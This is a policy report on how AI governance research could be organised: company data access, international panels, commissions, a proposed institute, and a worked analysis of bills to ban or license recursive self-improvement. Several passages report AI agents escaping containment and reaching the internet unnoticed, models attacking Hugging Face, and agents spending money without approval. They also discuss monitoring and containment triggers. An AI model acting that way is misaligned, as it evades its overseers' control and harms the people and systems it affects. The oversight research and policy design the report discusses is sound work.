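The most useful thing to request from a company is data, kept separate from its conclusions. Cotra argues that the science is too young to have settled methods, so nobody can develop safety standards while outsiders have to rely on opaque judgements about risk. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three figures that developers could report: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents, and how companies divide their computing power. These figures would be much more useful if rivals used the same definitions. For the liability study, a ministry could ask each developer how many times per million tasks its agents spent money without approval, and agree beforehand what counts as approval.

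Some data has to stay private, so outside researchers need the right to see it and publish their own conclusions. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also said evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

Even so, access does not guarantee publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this was to avoid helping other developers move faster, a reasonable concern given the subject. METR had kept the right to disclose when Anthropic redacted something and whether METR's conclusions depended on the missing material. Every contract should include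 that right. Contracts could also let a second group, such as a government testing body, read the redacted passages and say whether they support the conclusion.

A company should not control a study's funding once the study begins. According to The Decoder, Clark said at the Anthropic Institute's launch that he had "no concerns" about its research funding. That is encouraging, but his colleagues could still lose their budget in a bad year. A company that wants people to trust its research could pay several years' costs into an independent fund before anyone knows the results. METR relies on donations and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy, though AI companies have given it free access to their models. Nobody can test a private model without the owner's help, and the owner could withdraw that help after an unfavourable report. A fixed contract for access would reduce this risk.

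Employees need protection as well, since they may be the only people who know that a company has shelved a study. In May 2024 *Vox* reported that OpenAI had told departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the requirement after the report. California's transparency law now protects some whistleblowers, but it is aimed at employees who work on critical safety risks and would probably do little for an economist whose manager had suppressed a forecast of job losses. A client commissioning research can fill part of this gap by requiring the company to let its researchers speak to the client in private and to keep a dated list of every study it starts, including those it never publishes.

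## Expert panels, commissions and a proposed new institute

AI companies have the newest facts, academics have more time to think, and only public officials can turn advice into law. Governments therefore set up bodies that bring all three together, usually standing expert panels or temporary commissions. Wallsten argues that no existing body does the most basic thinking about AI governance, and he has designed a small institute to do it.

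### Boundary organisations

The political scientist David Guston developed the idea of a boundary organisation, a body that answers to both researchers and policymakers. *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) suggests that such a body helps useful knowledge pass between science and policy because it has to satisfy both groups. Scientists will stop taking part if its evidence is poor, and officials will stop reading its reports if they answer the wrong question or arrive too late.

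Guston's definition has three parts. The organisation produces things that both researchers and officials can use, such as an agreed measurement. Both groups take part in its work, along with professionals who mediate between them. The organisation is separately accountable to each group.

The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry have shared the costs of the Health Effects Institute in Boston since 1980, so neither can easily dictate its results. In the late 1990s, the agency justified a new limit on fine particles in the air with two studies that linked them to early death, and industry groups disputed the studies. The original researchers would not publish the confidential health data, so the institute chose an independent team to reanalyse it. In 2000 that team largely confirmed the findings. A similar body could settle an argument about an AI developer's private test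 results.

In *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (2001), Guston cites research on regulators' scientific advisers that found that some overlap between science and politics can produce better policy than strict separation. *Nondemarcated Spaces of Knowledge-Informed Policy Making*, however, argues that this model fits international organisations poorly, and that politics is more likely to shape the science than to be disciplined by it.

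### Two international panels

Two panels now assess AI for governments around the world. One published the second edition of its report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), in February. The United Nations created the other, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which published its preliminary report in July.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
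|---|---|---|
| Origin | The 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England | A General Assembly resolution of August 2025 |
| Authors | A writing team of over 30, within a group of more than 100 experts | 40 experts from all regions, serving three-year terms |
| Role of governments | More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | The General Assembly appoints the members, who promise not to take instructions from any government |
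| Subject | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI, except military uses |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |

Outside specialists read early drafts of the Safety Report. The government nominees, senior researchers, companies and civil society groups then review a full draft. The writers decide which comments to accept, so OpenAI or a government can object to a passage but can't block it. The contributors hold very different views. They include Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to change society slowly, and Tom Davidson of Forethought, which is preparing for a very fast transition.

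The 2026 edition looks ahead to 2030, using research by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI progress could plausibly slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. A ministry can test a plan against all three cases but will need other advice on how much to spend preparing for each.

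Parts of the report went out of date quickly. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May, a model had passed three hours on METR's test. The International AI Safety Report (2025) had already added two shorter updates, in October and November 2025, because its organisers recognised that one report a year was too slow.

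The Safety Report also has no secure institutional base. Its staff come from Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* points out that the international summits that led to the report still rely on an ad hoc secretariat. The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

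The UN panel has a firmer legal basis and worked faster. It first met in March 2026 and finished its preliminary report in about three months, after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* compares this with the six or seven years that the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, takes to complete each assessment. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers but have no such control over the AI panel's text.

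Governments disagreed about the panel's independence. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that developing countries wanted more influence over the panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for such influence. Nearly everyone wanted to keep large technology companies at a distance, yet four of the 40 members work mainly for American ones. The founding resolution did not settle how the panel would get its rules of procedure.

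Consensus has also affected what the panel writes. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares the panel's definition of AI with earlier ones from the OECD and the EU, and finds that mention of the people who design and train the systems has gradually disappeared. The omission may be accidental, since the panel's report attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. It still matters because officials often copy definitions into law, and a liability rule has to identify someone who can pay.

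The panel can respond to events between annual reports. On 21 September it released a brief on the OpenAI models that had attacked Hugging Face that summer. In its announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel warned that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could control more capable agents. The brief separates what happened from what such agents might do later, which is useful for long-range work, and it does not predict a severe loss of control. But the panel released the brief before editing was complete, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that these briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

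The ban on military subjects leaves a large gap. The panel could not study, for example, who controls an AI model after a defence ministry has bought it. The panel also has only weak means of influencing decisions. It reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and no government has a duty to respond to its findings. The Dialogue's first session, in July, was open to all 193 UN member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The panel's web page for its *Preliminary Report* gives May 2027 as the date of the next session.

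Agreement between the two panels would not give a commissioner independent confirmation, because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and two other UN panel members were senior advisers on the report.

Both panels summarise existing research, so they cannot answer questions that researchers have not studied. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but Wallsten points out that the group could not assess whether the frameworks reduce risk, because the necessary studies do not exist. The UN panel identified more than 40 types of governance instrument but found only limited evidence about how well they work. If a ministry wanted to know who should pay for losses caused by AI agents, either panel could summarise how often agents break their instructions, but someone else would have to design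 the insurance scheme.

### Two temporary commissions

A temporary commission can recommend specific laws. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and its 15 members included senior people from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The commission sent Congress recommendations throughout 2020 and drafted legal text for many of them, which let Congress put some into the defence act that became law in January 2021. It published its final report of more than 700 pages that March and closed in October.

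California's working group on frontier models was smaller and faster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in September 2024 and asked three scholars to lead a study of what the state should do instead. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They published a draft for comment in March 2025 and a final version in June. The group took no position on any bill, but Senator Scott Wiener revised SB 53 to reflect its advice, and Newsom signed it that September.

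| Body | Recommendation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| National commission | Move the Pentagon's AI centre closer to the department's leaders | Congress put it under the deputy defence secretary in 2021 |
| National commission | Give academics access to computing power through a national research resource | Congress ordered a plan in 2021, and a pilot opened in January 2024 |
| National commission | Support American chip factories, including a 40% tax credit | A 2022 law provided grants and a 25% credit |
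| National commission | Found an academy to train digital specialists for government | Congress did not act on it |
| California group | Require developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents | SB 53 does both |
| California group | Protect whistleblowers | SB 53 protects some employees |
| California group | Give legal protection to outside researchers who test models for dangers | SB 53 left this out |

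Both bodies gave legislators proposals when they could use them, which the UN panel's mandate does not allow it to do. This doesn't prove that either body caused the laws, because chip companies and many members of Congress also wanted the subsidies, and Wiener had supported whistleblower protection before the California group met.

The national commission also had problems with independence and openness. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had to go to court to establish that the commission was subject to open-records and open-meetings laws. CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt had invested in AI companies while he was chairman, though it found no sign that he broke any ethics rule. People with recent experience of the industry often have such interests, so a commission should publish its members' interests before it starts work.

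A fixed end date makes it easier to recruit prominent people, who may give a commission two years but not ten. It also forces the members to finish while legislators are still interested and leaves them no budget to protect.

The disadvantage is that nobody has to correct the advice after a commission closes. ChatGPT appeared 20 months after the national commission's final report and more than a year after the commission closed. Schmidt funded a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which hired many of the commission's staff. This preserved their expertise but left the work dependent on one donor and without an official mandate. SB 53 requires a yearly review of its definitions, but nobody has to revisit the California group's broader reasoning. Whoever sets up a commission could solve this cheaply by paying a university to score its forecasts and update its advice for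 five years after it closes.

### Wallsten's inventory of existing bodies

Wallsten thinks AI governance lacks the basic concepts that nuclear strategists eventually developed. He notes that people use "AI safety" to mean at least four things: making AI pursue the goals its designers intend, testing for dangerous abilities, making everyday products reliable, and designing institutions to govern AI. So two governments can sign the same declaration on AI safety and expect different work to follow.

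To find out who might develop better concepts, Wallsten listed ten institutions and networks, including CSET, the British and American testing institutes, the Partnership on AI, the OECD's AI observatory and, as an analogy, the IPCC. He found none that combines sustained basic research with technical skill, independence and stable long-term funding.

He blames the problems of government bodies on political fragility. His strongest example is the American AI Safety Institute. Britain's institute is a weaker example because Britain's record has been steadier since the institute changed its name.

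University politics can end a centre even when it has money, as happened to the Future of Humanity Institute. Wallsten argues that bodies funded by several companies drift towards whatever all of them can accept. He also warns against relying on a single well-intentioned donor, since the institution fails if that donor loses interest.

The last danger is that institutions choose questions because they are easy to answer. Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. The board has unusually strong protection because Meta put $280 million into a trust for it and cannot take the money back. But Wallsten complains that the board only reviews individual content decisions because that work is concrete and achievable. He makes the same criticism of testing institutes, which test models because they can measure the results.

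The inventory's ten entries are too few to show that nobody does this work. It omits GovAI, LawAI and Forethought, whose research is closer to what Wallsten wants than the Oversight Board's is. He mentions GovAI elsewhere and argues that groups like it work on separate pieces of the problem with short grants. This is a fair description of many of them, but it may justify longer grants rather than a new institute.

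### Fourteen scholars and $12 million a year

Wallsten's institute would have 26 permanent staff, including ten senior scholars and four postdoctoral researchers. Each year, 20 to 30 visitors would stay for three to six months, so professors could contribute without giving up their permanent posts. The scholars would choose their own subjects within a set of shared questions, such as what would make competition between AI powers stable and whether countries can verify an agreement.

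An editor would help the institute's researchers make their papers readable for officials, and one person would track upcoming decisions and get the right paper to the people making them. Wallsten would put the institute outside Washington and Brussels so that its staff would be less tempted to court politicians. It would be far smaller than the proposed "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. The most detailed plan for that project calls for €35 billion and 3,000 staff.

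The itemised budget comes to $11.62 million a year, or $830,000 for each of the 14 scholars. Their pay accounts for about $214,000 of that on average, and the rest covers visitors, events, administration, a building and a reserve. If 25 visitors each stayed four and a half months, they would add the equivalent of about nine full-time researchers and lower the cost to roughly $500,000 per full-time researcher.

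A $250 million endowment would have to pay out about 4.6% a year to cover this budget. With inflation at 3%, the fund would need to earn nearly 8% a year to keep its real value. If it earned only 6%, it could safely spend about $7.5 million a year, leaving more than a third of the budget unfunded.

The Santa Fe Institute, the independent research centre on which Wallsten models his proposed institute's structure, shows how hard it is to raise a large endowment. Its founders hoped for $300 million. Forty years later it runs on about $9–11 million a year and has had recurring deficits. Wallsten's appendix therefore also describes combining grants, membership fees and a smaller endowment. A $50 million endowment would cover about a fifth of the proposed institute's costs, but the institute would then have to please donors every year, which the full endowment was supposed to prevent.

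Wallsten suggests that AI companies could provide the $250 million, about one six-thousandth of Anthropic's value when it sold shares in November. Donors would have no seats on the board, no veto and no right to take the money back. He accepts that founders have the most influence at the beginning, when they choose the trustees and write the mandate. A company that had already chosen friendly trustees would not need to threaten the budget later. An outside body, such as a group of national science academies, could reduce this risk by appointing the first board.

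### Whether the institute needs access to AI models

Wallsten argues that his scholars could work without private models or training data. To develop deterrence theory, nuclear strategists needed to know how destructive the weapons were, how quickly they could arrive and what each side wanted, but they did not need enriched uranium. He adds that an institute that depends on companies for access has a reason not to offend them.

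He is right about much of the proposed research. A scholar can study whether export controls slowed earlier technologies, or build a mathematical model of companies racing one another, without seeing inside an AI system. Keeping away from the companies would also make it easier to publish conclusions they dislike.

RAND's analysts had secret information about the bombers they studied. The equivalent information about AI includes how much AI speeds up AI research and how far a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones. Developers hold most of this information, and METR needed Anthropic's internal data to estimate that company's rate of progress. Without such figures, a model of an AI race could be mathematically sound but fail to match the actual race.

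The institute's planned products include an annual assessment of whether safety frameworks really constrain developers, and investigations of incidents. Both would be especially hard to produce from public documents. An assessor would need to know whether staff followed a framework when a deadline approached, and could not learn this from the framework's text. Investigating incidents requires logs and witnesses. The UN panel observes that most countries already depend on AI systems they cannot inspect or audit, and an institute without access could not inspect or audit them either.

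The scholars therefore need some private information, but they don't need to run models themselves. A testing body could answer their written questions or let a few researchers read confidential results under an agreement that protects their right to publish. This would preserve most of the independence Wallsten wants. The institute would still have to say which of its conclusions depend on evidence that readers cannot check.

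### Objections to a new institute

Existing institutions might do the job with more money. Wallsten discusses researchers who would adapt the methods of aviation safety and arms control to AI instead of developing new concepts, but he replies that nobody yet understands competition in AI well enough to know which methods to adapt. His reply justifies more basic research but doesn't show that a new institution is needed to do it. CSET spends an estimated $8–10 million a year, so another $12 million would more than double its budget. It already has staff and contacts, though Georgetown's decisions could still affect it.

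Klein and Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment proposed in 2024 that several bodies should share the work of governing AI. Wallsten answers that these bodies would need a common vocabulary before they could cooperate, and that the field has too few good people to divide among several institutes. He argues that nuclear strategy came mainly from RAND and spread from there. The history is more mixed, since Bernard Brodie published his early work on deterrence at Yale before he joined RAND, and Thomas Schelling spent most of his career at universities. Competing groups would also be more likely to notice one another's mistakes.

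The most basic objection is that this kind of planning may not work for AI. Only a few states held nuclear weapons, and the disaster they feared was easy to define. AI has millions of users and a wide range of possible harms, so its governance may have to develop piece by piece, as the internet's did. Wallsten concedes this could be true, but replies that democracies have spent two decades trying to correct the internet's failures. He adds that an unnecessary institute would cost only about $12 million a year, while a lack of good concepts could cost much more.

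That comparison supports paying for research, but it doesn't show that this institute would produce the missing concepts. Wallsten doesn't estimate its chance of success. The institute would also take talented people away from other work, and his $12 million figure doesn't account for that loss.

The institute may also take too long to produce results. Wallsten expects it to reach full size in its fourth or fifth year and says its deepest work could take a decade or more. If it opened in 2027, it might produce its main ideas between 2032 and 2037, while experts in the spring 2026 survey saw a 25% chance of AGI by 2039. AI systems may also be able to build formal models of competition well before then. A funder following MacAskill and Moorhouse's approach would prioritize questions that people must answer before they can trust AI with the rest, such as how to verify an agreement between rival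 states.

A funder could test the idea without committing $250 million. Wallsten's plan starts with three or four resident scholars and a first-year budget of $3–5 million. The funder could give a similar sum to an existing institute to work on the same question, then ask officials with no connection to either group which results they used.

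## A worked example of dividing one analysis among institutions

Suppose a committee of the US House of Representatives is considering a bill on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Before it votes, the committee wants an analysis of whether to ban or license RSI and what should trigger the rule. Members of Congress have already proposed bans, but no single institution has the facts, skills and authority to answer both questions.

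### The bills and the arguments

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and released it on 23 September. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The act would ban such systems permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet department had written safety rules. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

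The act also covers systems that are not yet superintelligent. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the act lists six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence, and that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

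In November, Casar called for a "skinny bill" banning only RSI, which he thought might win Republican support in the next Congress. When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, he referred to the broader act, so the narrow proposal does not yet have its own definition.

The committee could also compare two other proposals. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that Representative Ro Khanna plans to ban self-improving models only until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. The agency would license frontier models, and independent auditors would work inside each frontier developer. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), sponsored by Senator Josh Hawley, would have the Energy Department set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI.

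Supporters of a ban argue that companies are already losing control of their systems. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office cites an incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found a way onto the internet and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. The incident is evidence of poor containment, not of self-improvement, but the same companies would have to contain any AI that did their research. Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should not wait for another warning.

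Reason's main objection is that the act would outlaw AI already in use, since its sponsors say that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI." Better drafting could fix this. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary but opposes a permanent ban by one country. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry reject a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. This objection is serious for a ban but much weaker for inspections, which need not slow anyone down.

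### How much AI research AI now does

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of AI research that AI does. The best evidence is METR's study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

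Other reasonable ways of calculating the result gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that the figure may have dropped because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration applies only to the current pace. METR attributed a larger share of the speed-up in late 2025 to other causes.

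In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. He also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The committee can reasonably conclude that AI is speeding up research at one leading developer, but it can't yet say by how much across the industry.

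### Who does each step

The table divides the work among American institutions. The science team at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) would manage the whole project and pass results from one group to the next. The numerical limits are examples.

| Step | Who leads | Who checks | What they deliver | Sign that it went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define the activity | GAO's science team | University computer scientists and the House's bill drafters | A one-page definition, tried on 20 real research projects | Engineers disagree about more than four of the projects |
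| Gather facts | METR, working inside the developers | The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which reads any redacted evidence | Comparable figures from each developer | Every figure comes from a company's public statements |
| Forecast | Forecasting Research Institute | Metaculus forecasters, answering the same questions separately | Probabilities with dates, and a simple trend line | Nobody could score the forecasts later |
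| Write scenarios | RAND | Defence and trade officials, and a researcher who expects slow change | Three futures for testing the bills | Every future favours the same bill |
| Compare options | A university team of lawyers and economists | Two think tanks with opposing views, which may publish dissents | Costs and benefits of each option, with no recommendation | The team leaves out inspection or doing nothing |
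| Check legal authority and likely lawsuits | Congressional Research Service lawyers | An outside litigator paid to attack the draft | A list of legal weaknesses and alternative wording | The lawyers first see the bill after the committee has settled it |
| Decide | The House committee, then both chambers | Members of the minority party, with equal access to the analysts | A vote, with published reasons | The law leaves an agency to decide how much risk is acceptable |
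| Monitor | The testing centre, or the agency that the law creates | GAO, while a university keeps copies of the public data | Figures every three months and a yearly score for old forecasts | A developer crosses the trigger and no official responds |

Another organisation should check METR's work, despite METR's experience. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its study, but Khanna says he based his bill partly on talks with METR. Opponents of the bill could fairly complain if METR also supplied the committee's only facts. The developers have a larger conflict of interest, so they should provide data and correct technical errors but have no power to approve the conclusions.

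### Defining the activity

An engineer who asks a chatbot to fix some training code is using AI to speed up AI research. So is a company whose agents choose experiments, run them overnight and build the results into its next model. A ban on recursive self-improvement should cover the second activity but not the first.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act regulates what a system is able to do. Any model that programs well has some capacity to accelerate AI research, so the Act's approach could affect ordinary customers who use such a model to build websites. A rule regulating the use of models to accelerate AI research would not affect these customers, but inspectors could enforce it only with access to the developers' internal work.

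The committee's first draft could regulate any process in which an AI system chooses, carries out and applies changes to a frontier model's training without a person reviewing each important change. A company might evade this by hiring someone to approve every change without examining it. Anthropic's employment data suggest that human review is already under strain. The definition should therefore require evidence that reviewers examine the changes, such as how long they spend on each one and how often they reject one.

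### Forecasts, scenarios and options

The most important forecast is whether each improvement in AI will make the next one larger or smaller. In July 2026, METR's Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a paper that models whether this feedback could sustain itself.

As a simplified example, suppose AI improves by 10% in one round of research. If each round's gain is 1.2 times the previous one, the gain reaches 62% per round after ten more rounds. If it is 0.8 times, the gain falls to about 1%. Forecasters who don't know whether the true ratio is above or below one can't tell the committee whether to expect an explosion or a slowdown.

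Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away, though he accepts that the estimates may be wrong or bottlenecks may appear. The committee should turn such claims into questions that someone can score. For example, will an outside evaluator find by December 2027 that any developer is progressing more than three times as fast as it was before October 2025? Because forecasts about the effects of a law are weaker than ordinary forecasts, the analysts should use scenarios to compare the bills.

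In the first scenario, the feedback sustains itself and only the United States restricts it. An American ban might prevent an accident at home but give Chinese developers time to catch up. In the second, both countries accept inspections, and a ban works much better because neither has to trust the other's promises. In the third, the gains fade, and a ban delays useful research for little benefit.

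Licensing with inspections works tolerably well in all three if inspectors can keep up. METR took 11 weeks to study one company. If the company worked at twice its old pace, it would make 22 weeks' worth of progress during a study that long, so a licensing agency would need to measure continuously. A reporting rule costs less but cannot stop a dangerous project. The committee must decide how much useful research to give up for more protection.

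### Choosing a trigger

A legal duty should not depend on a research speed-up of exactly two times, though that is an obvious trigger, because a company and an evaluator could disagree about whether it had been reached. The differences between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report show how easily this could happen. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97, just below the trigger, from figures in the private version, and that Anthropic thought its own central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

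The law should also set a fixed baseline period, such as March 2024 to October 2025. If an agency instead compared each year with the year before, a developer that kept working at twice its old pace would soon show no acceleration. The law should also specify whether all acceleration counts or only the part that AI causes.

Congress could use two triggers. The first, an estimate of 1.5 times the baseline, would start an inspection. Uncertainty about whether a developer had crossed that threshold would also be a reason to inspect. The second, for an order to stop, would depend on events that inspectors can verify, such as an AI system changing its successor's training without human review, or escaping containment while doing research. METR's May review of an earlier Anthropic report supports setting the first trigger early. METR thought Anthropic's argument overlooked that research could accelerate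 substantially before AI automated all of it.

A temporary ban also needs a condition for ending it. Otherwise each side will claim that the evidence supports its position. One possible condition is that two independent teams fail to get past a developer's containment and that the agency can halt a training run within minutes. If no developer can meet the condition after a year, Congress should review both the condition and the ban.

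### Legal authority and lawsuits

Existing powers are a poor basis for a ban. Export controls do not clearly cover research that American staff do on a company's own premises, and LawAI surveyed existing powers and found none that would support a complete licensing system. Now that *Chevron* deference has ended, Congress should state explicitly which terms the agency may define.

A company would probably challenge the criminal penalties as too vague. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that depended on whether a crime involved a "serious potential risk" of injury, because judges could not apply it predictably. The phrase "could lead to" in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is open to a similar objection, especially since Reason reports that the penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. A list of prohibited actions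 would be easier to defend.

Developers might also argue that writing and sharing model code is protected speech, or demand compensation if the government destroys a model. No one can be sure how judges would rule on either claim. The lawyers should mark which sections could survive if a court struck down the rest, so that a ruling against the criminal penalties would not also end inspections.

### Deriving a rough cost

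A starting point is the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which produced 750 reports in 23 years, or about 33 a year. At its final annual budget of $22 million, each report would cost about $0.7 million.

This study could cost several times more or less than that figure. The average includes short background papers, so a full assessment cost more. Prices have slightly more than doubled since 1995, which raises the average to about $1.4 million in today's money. AI specialists are also unusually expensive. Graves estimates that an equivalent office would now cost $100 million a year, or about $3 million for each of the same 33 reports. But the committee could spend much less by using research that others have already paid for.

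METR's study helps estimate the cost of gathering facts. It took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for 11 weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. Studying OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in the same way would take 110 person-weeks, a little over two person-years. If a person-year costs $400,000, including overheads, that would cost about $850,000. Secure storage, access agreements and a second team to check the evidence might raise the total to $1.2 million.

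### Two years or six months before a vote

These schedules and costs are illustrations, not quotations from the institutions involved.

| Step | Two-year plan | Six-month plan | What the shorter plan loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define | Months 1–3, $150,000: full trial on 20 projects | Weeks 1–3, $50,000: trial on five projects | Confidence that the definition has no large loophole |
| Gather facts | Months 3–12, $1.2 million: studies at four developers | Weeks 2–12, $250,000: reuse METR's Anthropic study and send written questions to the others | Independent evidence about three of the four developers |
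| Forecast | Months 6–16, $300,000: two rounds, including effects of each bill | Weeks 8–11, $100,000: one round on AI progress, starting from existing surveys | Any tested estimate of what each bill would change |
| Scenarios | Months 8–11, $300,000: new exercises with officials | Weeks 6–9, $50,000: no new scenarios, adapt the British government's | Detail on China and on American law |
| Compare options | Months 10–17, $600,000: five options | Weeks 10–18, $200,000: a temporary ban, licensing and inspection | Cost estimates for smaller companies and other industries |
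| Legal check | Months 2–18, $300,000: repeated review of drafts | Weeks 4–18, $100,000: one review, starting from LawAI's survey | A second chance to find flaws after redrafting |
| Decide | Months 19–24, $50,000 for briefings | Weeks 19–26, $50,000 for briefings | Time for public comment |
| Total before the vote | $2.9 million | $0.8 million | |

Monitoring might cost another $500,000 a year under either plan. It should stay in the six-month plan, because a law based on weaker evidence will need correcting sooner.

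The shorter plan could support compulsory reporting, inspections and a temporary ban on narrowly defined activities, but not a permanent ban with long prison sentences, because nobody would have tested the definition properly or measured most of the industry. If the other developers refused to answer the written questions, the committee could subpoena them, but a legal fight might use up the six months. The final report would then have to state that its facts came mostly from one company.

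The two-year plan, by contrast, could finish too late. If progress continued at twice its old rate, developers would make as much progress before the vote as they used to make in four years. If Mowshowitz's extrapolation proved right, full RSI would arrive before the study was finished. A study that began with the new Congress in January 2027 would also have little room for delay, because any bill that had not passed by 3 January 2029 would lapse.

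The committee should therefore start both plans at once and treat the first six months of the longer study as the shorter one. It could vote in mid-2027 on reporting, inspections and a narrow temporary ban, while METR and the testing centre sought access to the other developers. The law could require a second vote by autumn 2028 on replacing the ban with licensing, and keep the ban in force until Congress decided. Together, the two plans would probably cost a little over $3 million, since much of the early work would serve both votes.
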